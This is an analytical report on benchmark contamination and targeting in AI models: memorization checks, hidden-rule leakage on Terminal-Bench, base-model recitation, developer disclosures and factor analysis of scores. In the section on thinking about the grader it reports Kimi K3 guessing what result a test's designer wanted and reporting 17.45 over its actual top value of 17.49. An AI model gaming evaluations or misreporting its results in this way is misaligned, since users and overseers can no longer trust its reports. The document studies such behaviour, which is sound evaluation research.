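Familiarity with the format probably isn't the cause, since the altered tasks keep the original format. Brittleness is harder to rule out. A model that has never seen DeepSWE might still overlook an unusual filename requirement because most programming projects don't have it.

To check how models handle small variations, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple prompts in families of four closely related questions and tested 18 models on them in *Humanity's First Exam*. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got all four questions right in only 85.8% of families. Independent errors would explain most of that gap, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would then get all four right about 89% of the time.

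One example of a model solving a familiar task and failing an altered version of it is very weak evidence of memorization, because the failure could be a stray mistake. Such mistakes cannot explain the MaxxBench drops, however, because they would lower the scores on both versions.

### Rules the model was never shown

Memorization can leave more specific evidence than a lower score. Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to do through the command line and grades the results with automatic tests that the agent cannot see while it works. If an agent cites a rule that appears only in those tests, it must have guessed the rule or learned it somewhere else.

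In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 did this in 23.3% of its attempts, treating the hidden rules as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 still applied the old rule. This is more informative than an ordinary drop in score, which could come from general brittleness, because K3.1 made exactly the mistake that knowledge of the original test would cause.

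Qin and colleagues repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the first, the model solved each task, and a second language model checked whether its reasoning mentioned hidden rules that were absent from the instructions and all earlier tool output. In the second, they prompted the model to list the instructions it had received. Each model made one attempt per task.

| Tasks where the model appeared to state a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
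|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. The second method gives higher numbers for both models, probably in part because asking for a list of instructions encourages guessing. The counts also depend on an automatic judge, and Qin and colleagues call the statements it found "candidates".

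Some of these candidates are less convincing than others. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and does not mention vocal ranges, yet K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. But music textbooks also give ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on such textbooks might produce them anyway.

A task called foodstuff-beta-activity is better evidence. K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to do so, but it left the correction out because it wrongly concluded that its instructions forbade it. The hidden test accepted the resulting answer. A model that was just guessing would have had little reason to invent a rule against a correction that its own physical reasoning supported.

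The comparison with K3 also shows roughly when the model learned the rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a post-trained version of K3, which came out in July, so the difference between them probably comes from the later training.

Neither familiarity with the format nor brittleness can explain knowledge of a particular hidden rule. The remaining explanations are that the training included the Terminal-Bench tasks themselves, or that it included lookalike tasks whose tests happened to enforce the same rules. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn such a rule without reading it, because attempts that break it earn no reward.

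### Reciting the rest of the test

Qin and colleagues found much stronger evidence of memorization in base models. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a test question. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered and checked whether the additional text matched other questions from the same test. A match had to include the complete question, any answer options and the correct answer.

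They tried this on four base models and 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's Python exercises, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. ERNIE often wrote out the questions in the order of the test file, and it copied a spelling mistake ("examble") from one of the exercises.

Even exact matches can be misleading. All four models seemed to reproduce 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from memory. The test's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just been shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. The researchers do not count these matches as evidence of leakage.

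To show how much the leaks matter, they recalculated every score with the recited questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

This adjustment is much too harsh as an estimate of ability, because it assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the questions it recited. On GSM8K, for example, it recited 80.1% of the questions, so its adjusted score could not have been higher than 19.9% however good it was at arithmetic. A better approach is to look at how it did on the questions it did not recite, which follows from the published figures:

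| Benchmark | Share ERNIE recited | ERNIE's accuracy on recited questions | ERNIE's accuracy on the rest | Other three models, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 99% | 97% | 88% to 96% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 92% | 86% | 72% to 85% |
| GPQA-Main (difficult science) | 34.6% | 76% | 50% | 48% to 51% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE did far better on the questions it could recite, and no better than the other models on the rest, so its overall score of 59% seems inflated by about 9 points. On the two easier tests, it did almost as well on the questions it could not recite as on those it could. Those scores could be inflated too, since a model may have trained on a question without being able to reproduce it word for word. But ERNIE had the best score of the four on MATH-500, where the researchers found no complete matches, so it was probably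 a reasonably good model trained on badly contaminated data.

Recitation is the best method here for identifying memorized items, but it cannot rule out contamination. It also cannot detect lookalike training, where there is no original text to recite.

### Scrambling the question

Another method removes information from the question and looks for scores that are too high. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method with copies of the same model. In the baseline condition, one copy read the question and was told to pass on everything, and a second copy had to answer from what it received. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy received all their versions together.

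A model that works out its answers should do no better with damaged questions than with complete ones. Song and colleagues argue that if it does better, the fragments have probably triggered recall of something from its training. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Five models beat their baselines when given one damaged copy of a question, and ten did when given eight copies.

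A more ordinary explanation is that nine damaged versions of a question may together contain more of it than one attempt at a complete version, especially if the model is bad at passing questions on. The fairest comparison is between one noisy copy and the baseline, which also used a single copy. In that comparison, 112 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right and 150 changed from right to wrong, so damaging the questions did harm overall, as expected.

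Technical faults may also explain some of the scores. Qwen3.5-122B got 39 questions right in the baseline, none with three to seven noisy copies, and 54 with eight. Random guessing on 100 multiple-choice questions would almost certainly get some right, so the testing program was probably failing to deliver the questions or read the answers. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gain in the study, from 16% to 42%, but scored zero in three of the nine noisy conditions.

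The researchers count any gain over the baseline, even a single question, and all four gains for the model Seed-1.6-Flash were that small. The researchers also compare all nine noisy conditions with the same baseline score, so a baseline that was low by chance would make a model look suspicious in all nine. The experiment does not separate memorization from the other explanations. To do that, it would need a condition in which nine copies all relay the complete question, and a set of new questions that no model could have seen.

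### Thinking about the grader

A model's reasoning may also show what its training rewarded. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, published in July 2026, covers 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on the company's biology benchmarks. K3's scores on coding benchmarks were close to those of the leading models, but on most of these biology tests it did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. That gap could be a sign of targeting, or K3 could be better at code than at biology.

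K3 was more unusual in how often it wrote about being graded. In 61% of its runs, it mentioned a grader or a reference solution, or speculated about how the test was made. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

LatchBio then checked whether its own prompts were causing this by comparing two versions of one of its benchmarks. In the first, answers go in a file named "eval_answer". The second has every reference to evaluation removed. K3 showed signs of thinking about evaluation in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second, so those references were not needed to trigger the behavior.

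In some runs the habit affected the answer. K3 guessed which result the test's designer had in mind and then looked for an analysis that would produce it. In one case its top result had a value of 17.49, but it reported 17.45, the value of the result it guessed the designer wanted.

LatchBio found the mentions by searching for set phrases, and it regards its figures as a lower bound. But the search can also count innocent phrases. For example, a model that wrote "how the question is phrased" would be counted as speculating about how someone had made the test. LatchBio suspects that other models also think about evaluation but write about it less openly. If so, part of the difference between K3 and the other models is in how they write.

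The habit of mentioning evaluation doesn't seem to have raised K3's scores on these tests. Runs that did so tended to score lower and used about four times as much text as other runs. Hard tasks might explain this pattern, since a model that is stuck writes more, has more chances to mention a grader, and is more likely to fail.

A model could learn to think this way from any large amount of training against automatic graders, whichever benchmarks the graders resembled. Such thinking is therefore weak evidence that a developer targeted a particular test, and no evidence that the model memorized one. The Terminal-Bench results support treating this thinking and memorization as separate. Kimi K3 often wrote about graders, but while solving the tasks it appeared to state a hidden rule on only one of 63.

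### Accident or design

Even verbatim recitation doesn't show that anyone meant to train on a test. ERNIE writes out benchmark questions in order, probably because its training data contained the test file, perhaps many times. Someone could have added the file to raise the score, or it could have come in by accident with other web pages. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were probably accidental, since Olmo 3's developers published the data for anyone to inspect.

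It is somewhat harder to believe that Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained on Terminal-Bench tasks by accident, because developers choose post-training tasks much more deliberately than they choose web pages. But these tasks are hosted online, and someone collecting thousands of training tasks from many places might include them without checking their source. The model's output would be the same whether they were included deliberately or by accident.

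The methods also miss some deliberate targeting. If a company trained a model on thousands of varied problems similar to those on the test, the model might show no unusual drop on a fresh test and have no memorized test items to reproduce. Yet a model would fail both checks if its developer had carelessly left a test file in the web data.

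## What do developers disclose, and how much does it settle?

Developers could answer many questions that outside tests leave open, because they know what data they used, how many versions they tried and which scores they hoped to raise. They publish some of this information, but they choose what to include, and outsiders can verify only part of it.

### Two gold medals

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

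OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods very differently. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, wrote that the company had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time during the test. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that Google DeepMind had trained its model further with methods that could use more theorem-proving data. The company also gave the model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and "general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems".

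Wei described a method, while Luong and Lockhart also described data and instructions, which makes Google DeepMind's result sound more targeted. But a developer can use a general-purpose method on a very specific kind of problem. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* made this point, doubting that OpenAI had left math proofs out of its training altogether.

OpenAI's team was aiming at the contest. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei recalls wanting to make "a mad dash" for the IMO a few months beforehand, and colleague Sheryl Hsu found it inspiring "to push specifically for that". Both results therefore count as targeted gains, even if OpenAI's methods were as general as Wei said.

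According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. That suggests the system works for several kinds of task, but it doesn't show that training on proofs made a model better at anything else.

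Google DeepMind provided the most useful information after its announcement. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that the researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without the IMO material or instructions could reach the same score. If so, the hints and solutions made little difference. His statement is much more informative than a description of the company's intentions, because it indicates how much of the score depended on the targeted part. But it is unclear from the statement whether that system also lacked the extra training on theorem proving, which may have mattered more than the hints.

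The difference between the two announcements should change a reader's view very little, and discounting only Google DeepMind's score would penalize the company for disclosing more. The problems were new, so neither model could have memorized the answers, and both results are good evidence of skill at Olympiad mathematics. To predict how well each model would do at other work, a reader would need to know what problems OpenAI used in training.

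Outsiders could check the proofs but not how the models were trained. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's answers by the same criteria as the students', but Luong and Lockhart note that they did not review the system or the underlying model. OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade its proofs, then posted the proofs online. Testing the models on other problems was harder. For example, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* covers the public version of Deep Think, which Google called a "variation" of the one that won gold.

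Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If that is right, the medals were weak evidence of new progress, whatever a full account of the training would have shown.

### Who could see FrontierMath

A developer's access to a benchmark can matter as much as its training methods. FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

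A LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the arrangement widely known in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more.

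In the comments on the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in training. Several commenters wanted the agreement in writing. Others pointed out that a written agreement would not solve the larger problem, because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can test many small experimental models on the problems, keep the changes that raise the score, and apply them to its next large model. Occasional scores from an outside evaluator would be far less useful for choosing those changes.

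An OpenAI employee gave a more specific answer, quoted by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce. The employee wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had not trained on data derived from it, inspired by it or targeting it. According to the employee, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after finalizing its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

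If OpenAI's statement is true, it rules out training on the test items, training on similar data, and picking the version with the best FrontierMath score. The statement is one of the clearest any developer has made about a benchmark, but we have only OpenAI's word for it.

When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. There are more ordinary explanations for the gap than cheating. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had probably reached 25% with a version that used more computing power, and Epoch AI tested the public model on an updated set of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% was misleading mainly because people took it as the score of a product they would be able to use.

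### What the held-out problems showed

Besiroglu's comment had described a held-out set for checking OpenAI's results, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the company was still developing it. Epoch AI has since used held-out problems to look for signs that OpenAI's models do better on the ones OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives results for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest group of problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives them for a later model on all the tiers:

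| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro. That is correct, but the check is weaker than it looks because the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the others. GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-out problems, and if the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time. If the held-out problems are easier, they could hide some inflation in the score on the others. Epoch AI could correct for this by comparing the gap with that of a model from a company that has seen none of the problems.

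On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI has the solutions than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to one of about 25 points. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, but not Epoch AI's solutions, so in principle it could hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems.

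The question matters less for the newest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the benchmark's June 2026 revision, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems. That score matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain, and the model can have missed at most one of them. It must therefore be able to solve such problems without having seen the solutions. Claude Fable 5, whose developer has no special access, scored 87.8%.

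### The variants behind one ranking

Meta did not disclose how many versions of Llama 4 it had tried. Its Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, although users found it worse than some models ranked below it. The ranked version was "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article.

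The finding that Meta had tested 27 private variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The audit used records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. Google had 10 private variants in the same three months, and Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Developers did not have to publish a variant's score, so they could test many versions and release only the one voters liked best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and privately tested some variants for the study.

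How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests 20 variants and publishes the highest score, and found a gain of about 50 points. A model that leads another by 50 points wins roughly 57% of the votes between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new votes come in.

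The two estimates differ mostly because they are based on different amounts of variation in the variants' scores. The highest of 20 scores from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 variants requires a standard deviation of only about 5 points, roughly what chance would produce with 3,000 votes even if every variant were equally good.

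Real tests on the site give each side some support. When the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena rightly replied that a 17-point difference is within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and that 38-point difference is somewhat more than luck would usually produce.

LMArena is therefore right that new votes remove the benefit of luck, but they don't remove a real difference in how much voters like each version. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. That depends on whether the voters' favorite is also better at other work, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that it is. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of arena data, raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a similar test,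 from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to its human voters.

LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test variants, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Willison replies that this skips the main problem, which is that a developer can submit dozens of models and release only the winner. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private variants at once. LMArena instead planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would warn readers that luck may have raised the score, but not that the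 developer may have chosen the version that best suits the arena.

### Overlap between training and test data

A developer can search its training data for test questions and publish what it finds. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues looked at 30 developers for *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024) and found that only nine gave the public enough information to judge how much their training and test data overlapped. Four had released their training data, and five had published overlap statistics and explained how they calculated them.

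That count is two years old, and a higher one today would not necessarily mean more trustworthy scores. The usual filters missed almost all of the reworded MBPP exercises in Olmo 3's training data. A developer can therefore report honestly that it removed every match it found, even if the model was trained on reworded versions of most of the test. To interpret the report, a reader needs to know what the developer counted as a match and which stages of training it searched.

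Testing the model on newer material avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI reports on its release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have included older flaws, OpenAI also built a version of the test from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on how long it could work.

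The drop from 100% to 39% is hard to interpret, since the newer flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Comparing the models is more useful. GPT-6 Astra led by 21.5 points on the original test and by at least 27.5 on the new one, so its lead probably didn't come from having memorized old flaws. Twenty tasks is a small sample, though, and OpenAI designed the test.

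### Recent release pages

Release pages in 2026 contain a lot of information about test settings. OpenAI says each score is the highest the model reached at any effort level (how long it may reason), and that it ran the tests in a research environment that may differ slightly from the product. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files and write clean code that a project could accept. OpenAI says this prompt resembles one in its coding product and "was not optimized for the eval".

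That may be true, but instructions to write acceptable code could help on a test that rewards such code. On the main set, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%. To compare them properly, a reader would need to know whether the Claude models received similar instructions.

OpenAI also says that its changes to the harness for ARC-AGI-3 "do not specifically target" that test. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, reports a score of 99.9% with the changes and 62.7% with the standard harness. A change can have a large effect on a score whatever the developer intended, so readers learn more from seeing both figures than from a statement of intent.

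Release pages contain less detail about training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", and it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of tasks in business software, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise is probably a targeted gain, but OpenAI's phrase could describe practice on thousands of varied office tasks or on close copies of the ones in AutomationBench. Practice on varied tasks would be much more likely to help with a customer's own work.

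Comparisons with other companies' models are also hard to interpret, because a table may combine scores from different sources. Marie found this in four releases from the same week in September 2026. Google took most scores for rival models from the rivals' own reports, and Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Reusing published scores is fine if the test conditions match, but a company may test its new model with the latest harness at the highest effort while showing older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

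Developers report different scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Anthropic and Google give 75.4%, OpenAI gives 70.2%, and Meta gives 68.3%. OpenAI explains some of the difference in a footnote. Its figure comes from the benchmark's makers, who used a subset of tasks that works offline, while a recent Anthropic report used modified tasks and grading. Different versions of a test can therefore give the same model different scores without any cheating.

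### What "we did not target this test" leaves open

A developer who says "we did not target this test" might mean only that no test questions went into the training data. The same sentence could also mean that nobody at the company bought similar problems, tuned the harness or looked at the score before release. Both developers could be telling the truth, but their scores would deserve very different amounts of trust. More specific statements also leave gaps:

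| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad method was not "task-specific" | A method that works only for Olympiad problems | Training on large numbers of similar proofs |
| OpenAI agreed not to train on FrontierMath | Training on the test items | Lookalike data, and using scores to guide development |
| OpenAI did not train on data inspired by FrontierMath or use it to guide o3 | Both of those practices | Heavy investment in other difficult mathematics, and generous test settings |
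| The FrontierCode prompt "was not optimized for the eval" | Rewriting the prompt until the score rose | A prompt that suits the test anyway, and training aimed at it |

Some of these gaps are harmless. Investing in difficult mathematics is a reasonable way to make a model better at mathematics, and a developer shouldn't have to deny doing it. A useful disclosure would let readers judge the effect of each practice by answering questions like these:

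- Did the training data contain test items, reworded versions or solutions? Which stages of training did the developer search, and how?
- Did the developer buy, write or generate tasks that resemble the benchmark? How many, and how varied were they?
- Did anyone use scores on this benchmark, or a close relative, to choose training data or settings?
- How many versions of the model took the test, and how did the developer choose which score to publish? Can customers use that version?
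- Which harness, prompt, tools and effort level produced the score? Did the developer tune them on this benchmark, and did rival models get the same treatment?
- Who paid for the benchmark, and who could see the questions and solutions before the test?
- What does the model score without the targeted part, such as the hints, the lookalike data or the custom harness?
- How does it do on new problems that test the same skill?

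Outsiders can check some of what developers disclose. Anyone with the harness can rerun a public model, a leaderboard's operators can count the model variants a developer submitted, and a benchmark's makers can say who had access to the test. Claims about training are the hardest to check because the evidence is in the developer's own records. An auditor who could inspect those records could confirm when the developer downloaded a test or how many similar tasks it bought, without publishing the training data.

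## Do results across many benchmarks show general progress or many separate efforts?

Developers usually disclose targeting for one benchmark at a time, but their release pages report many. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Such a broad rise suggests general progress, because preparing for nineteen tests separately would take a lot of work, but a large developer could do that work. Statistical methods can show how closely scores on different tests move together, but finding out why is much harder.

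### Reducing a table to a few numbers

Suppose four models take four tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Office software | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 55 | 50 |

We can rebuild the table from each test's average score and two numbers per model. The first number is the model's overall level, which is its average score minus the average for all four models. This is −15 for A, −5 for B, 5 for C and 15 for D. The second is its lean toward mathematics, which is 5 for A and D and −5 for B and C. A model's score is the test's average plus the model's overall level, plus its lean if the test is in mathematics or minus its lean if not. For example, D's algebra score is 60 + 15 + 5 = 80, and its web browsing score is 40 + 15 − 5 = 50.

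Principal component analysis finds numbers like these automatically. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In this table, the first component gives all four tests equal weight and accounts for 83% of the variation. The second contrasts mathematics with computer work and accounts for the other 17%. Real scores also contain noise, so two components never account for all the variation.

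Even when one component accounts for most of the variation in a whole table of scores, two neighbouring models can differ on only one kind of test. D's average is 10 points higher than C's, but D scored 20 points higher on each mathematics test and the same on the others.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several scores on a benchmark from different reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest. It estimated missing scores from the five most similar cases in the data.

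The first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they range from 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others, and Epoch AI calls this component "General Capability".

The second component is much smaller. Models that score high on it tend to do well at office tasks, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio, and badly on two visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The analyst showed these weights to a colleague, who replied, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

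Epoch AI compared the components with those from random tables of the same shape to check whether they could be due to chance. The first was clearly larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Filling in missing scores from similar cases may have strengthened existing patterns, including differences between companies.

Later models show a similar split, which makes the second component more believable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 166 to Fable's 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 on a version limited to mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 on one limited to software engineering.

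### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a single component explains so much. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes different work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work and the scores still rise together.

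AI history has examples of both general progress and separate efforts. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, and then beat specialized systems on many language tasks.

We can't use correlations between benchmark scores to distinguish general progress from many separate efforts, because both produce the same table. Across countries, the number of hospitals and the length of paved roads rise together because rich countries can afford more of both, even though building a road doesn't produce a hospital. Newer AI models likewise tend to come from companies with more computing power, data and staff than before. If a separate team had raised each score in the invented table, principal component analysis would still have produced a large general component.

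Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other agentic work, and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on all benchmarks, that focus should have made them exceptional at mathematics too. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if training on it improved many other skills, so this doesn't settle the question either.

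Experiments that change the models' preparation are more informative. In the equal-preparation experiments, a single scale fitted small models' scores better after the models had practiced for each benchmark. This favors the deep reading, since the practice brought out something the benchmarks had in common. But the models needed separate practice for each benchmark to show it, which is roughly what we would expect under the contingent reading. The transfer experiments also suggest that the answer lies between these two extremes, since some gains carried over widely and others hardly at all.

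Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. Suppose an evaluator tests models A to D on a skill that no developer has worked on. D should do much better than A in the deep world, while all four should do about equally badly in the contingent world.

It is hard to judge how general models are by testing them on unusual benchmarks, because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training and so can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks would make the models look less general than they are.

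An evaluator could avoid the second problem by choosing the tasks before seeing any scores and publishing all the results. The evaluator could also test new models on fresh tasks of the same kind a year after the benchmark became known. If scores followed the general component only in the later test, developers probably had to work on the skill first.

The answer matters for forecasts. Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't keep adding training for one kind of task after another. In the contingent world, where progress comes from many separate efforts, AI would therefore keep improving on all kinds of tasks, but only while growth and investment funded each improvement. Developers could expect little improvement on tasks they had not worked on.

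### Separating ability from model size

Increasing a model's size could raise many scores at once. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to separate a model's size from its abilities, and its abilities from the quirks of individual tests.

Earlier studies had found a large general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), according to Kearns, analyzed 591 models and found one factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in their scores, which they named "Artificial General Ability". Ruan and colleagues (2024) analyzed 77 models on seven benchmarks, and their first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. Kearns suspected that these general factors mostly reflected model size.

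The thesis starts from factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study human abilities:

B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, F contains each model's abilities (the factors), and L describes how much each test depends on each ability. E is the part of a score specific to one test, such as the effect of confusing wording or an error in the answer key. Principal component analysis has no E, so it counts those quirks as part of the models' abilities.

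Kearns then lets size influence each ability:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

Size here is the number of weights, and w is how strongly size affects that ability. The thesis also transforms the scores because, on multiple-choice tests, weak models get some answers right by guessing and gains get smaller as scores approach 100%.

The data are the results of 4,395 public models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. With raw scores and no allowance for size, one factor dominated. With both changes, it gave way to two large factors and a smaller one. Kearns concludes that the general factor was best explained as a stand-in for size. But the thesis also reports what happened when only the scores were transformed:

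| Analysis | Largest factor | Second-largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

Transforming the scores split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. The conclusion about size therefore doesn't follow from this comparison.

Finding several factors does not rule out a general ability either. The analysis allowed the factors to correlate with one another, and the three main ones all rose with model size, so they could share a cause. A simpler check in the thesis is also consistent with a general ability. The average correlation between the 19 groups of questions was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. Among models of the same size, those that did better on one group still tended to do better on the others.

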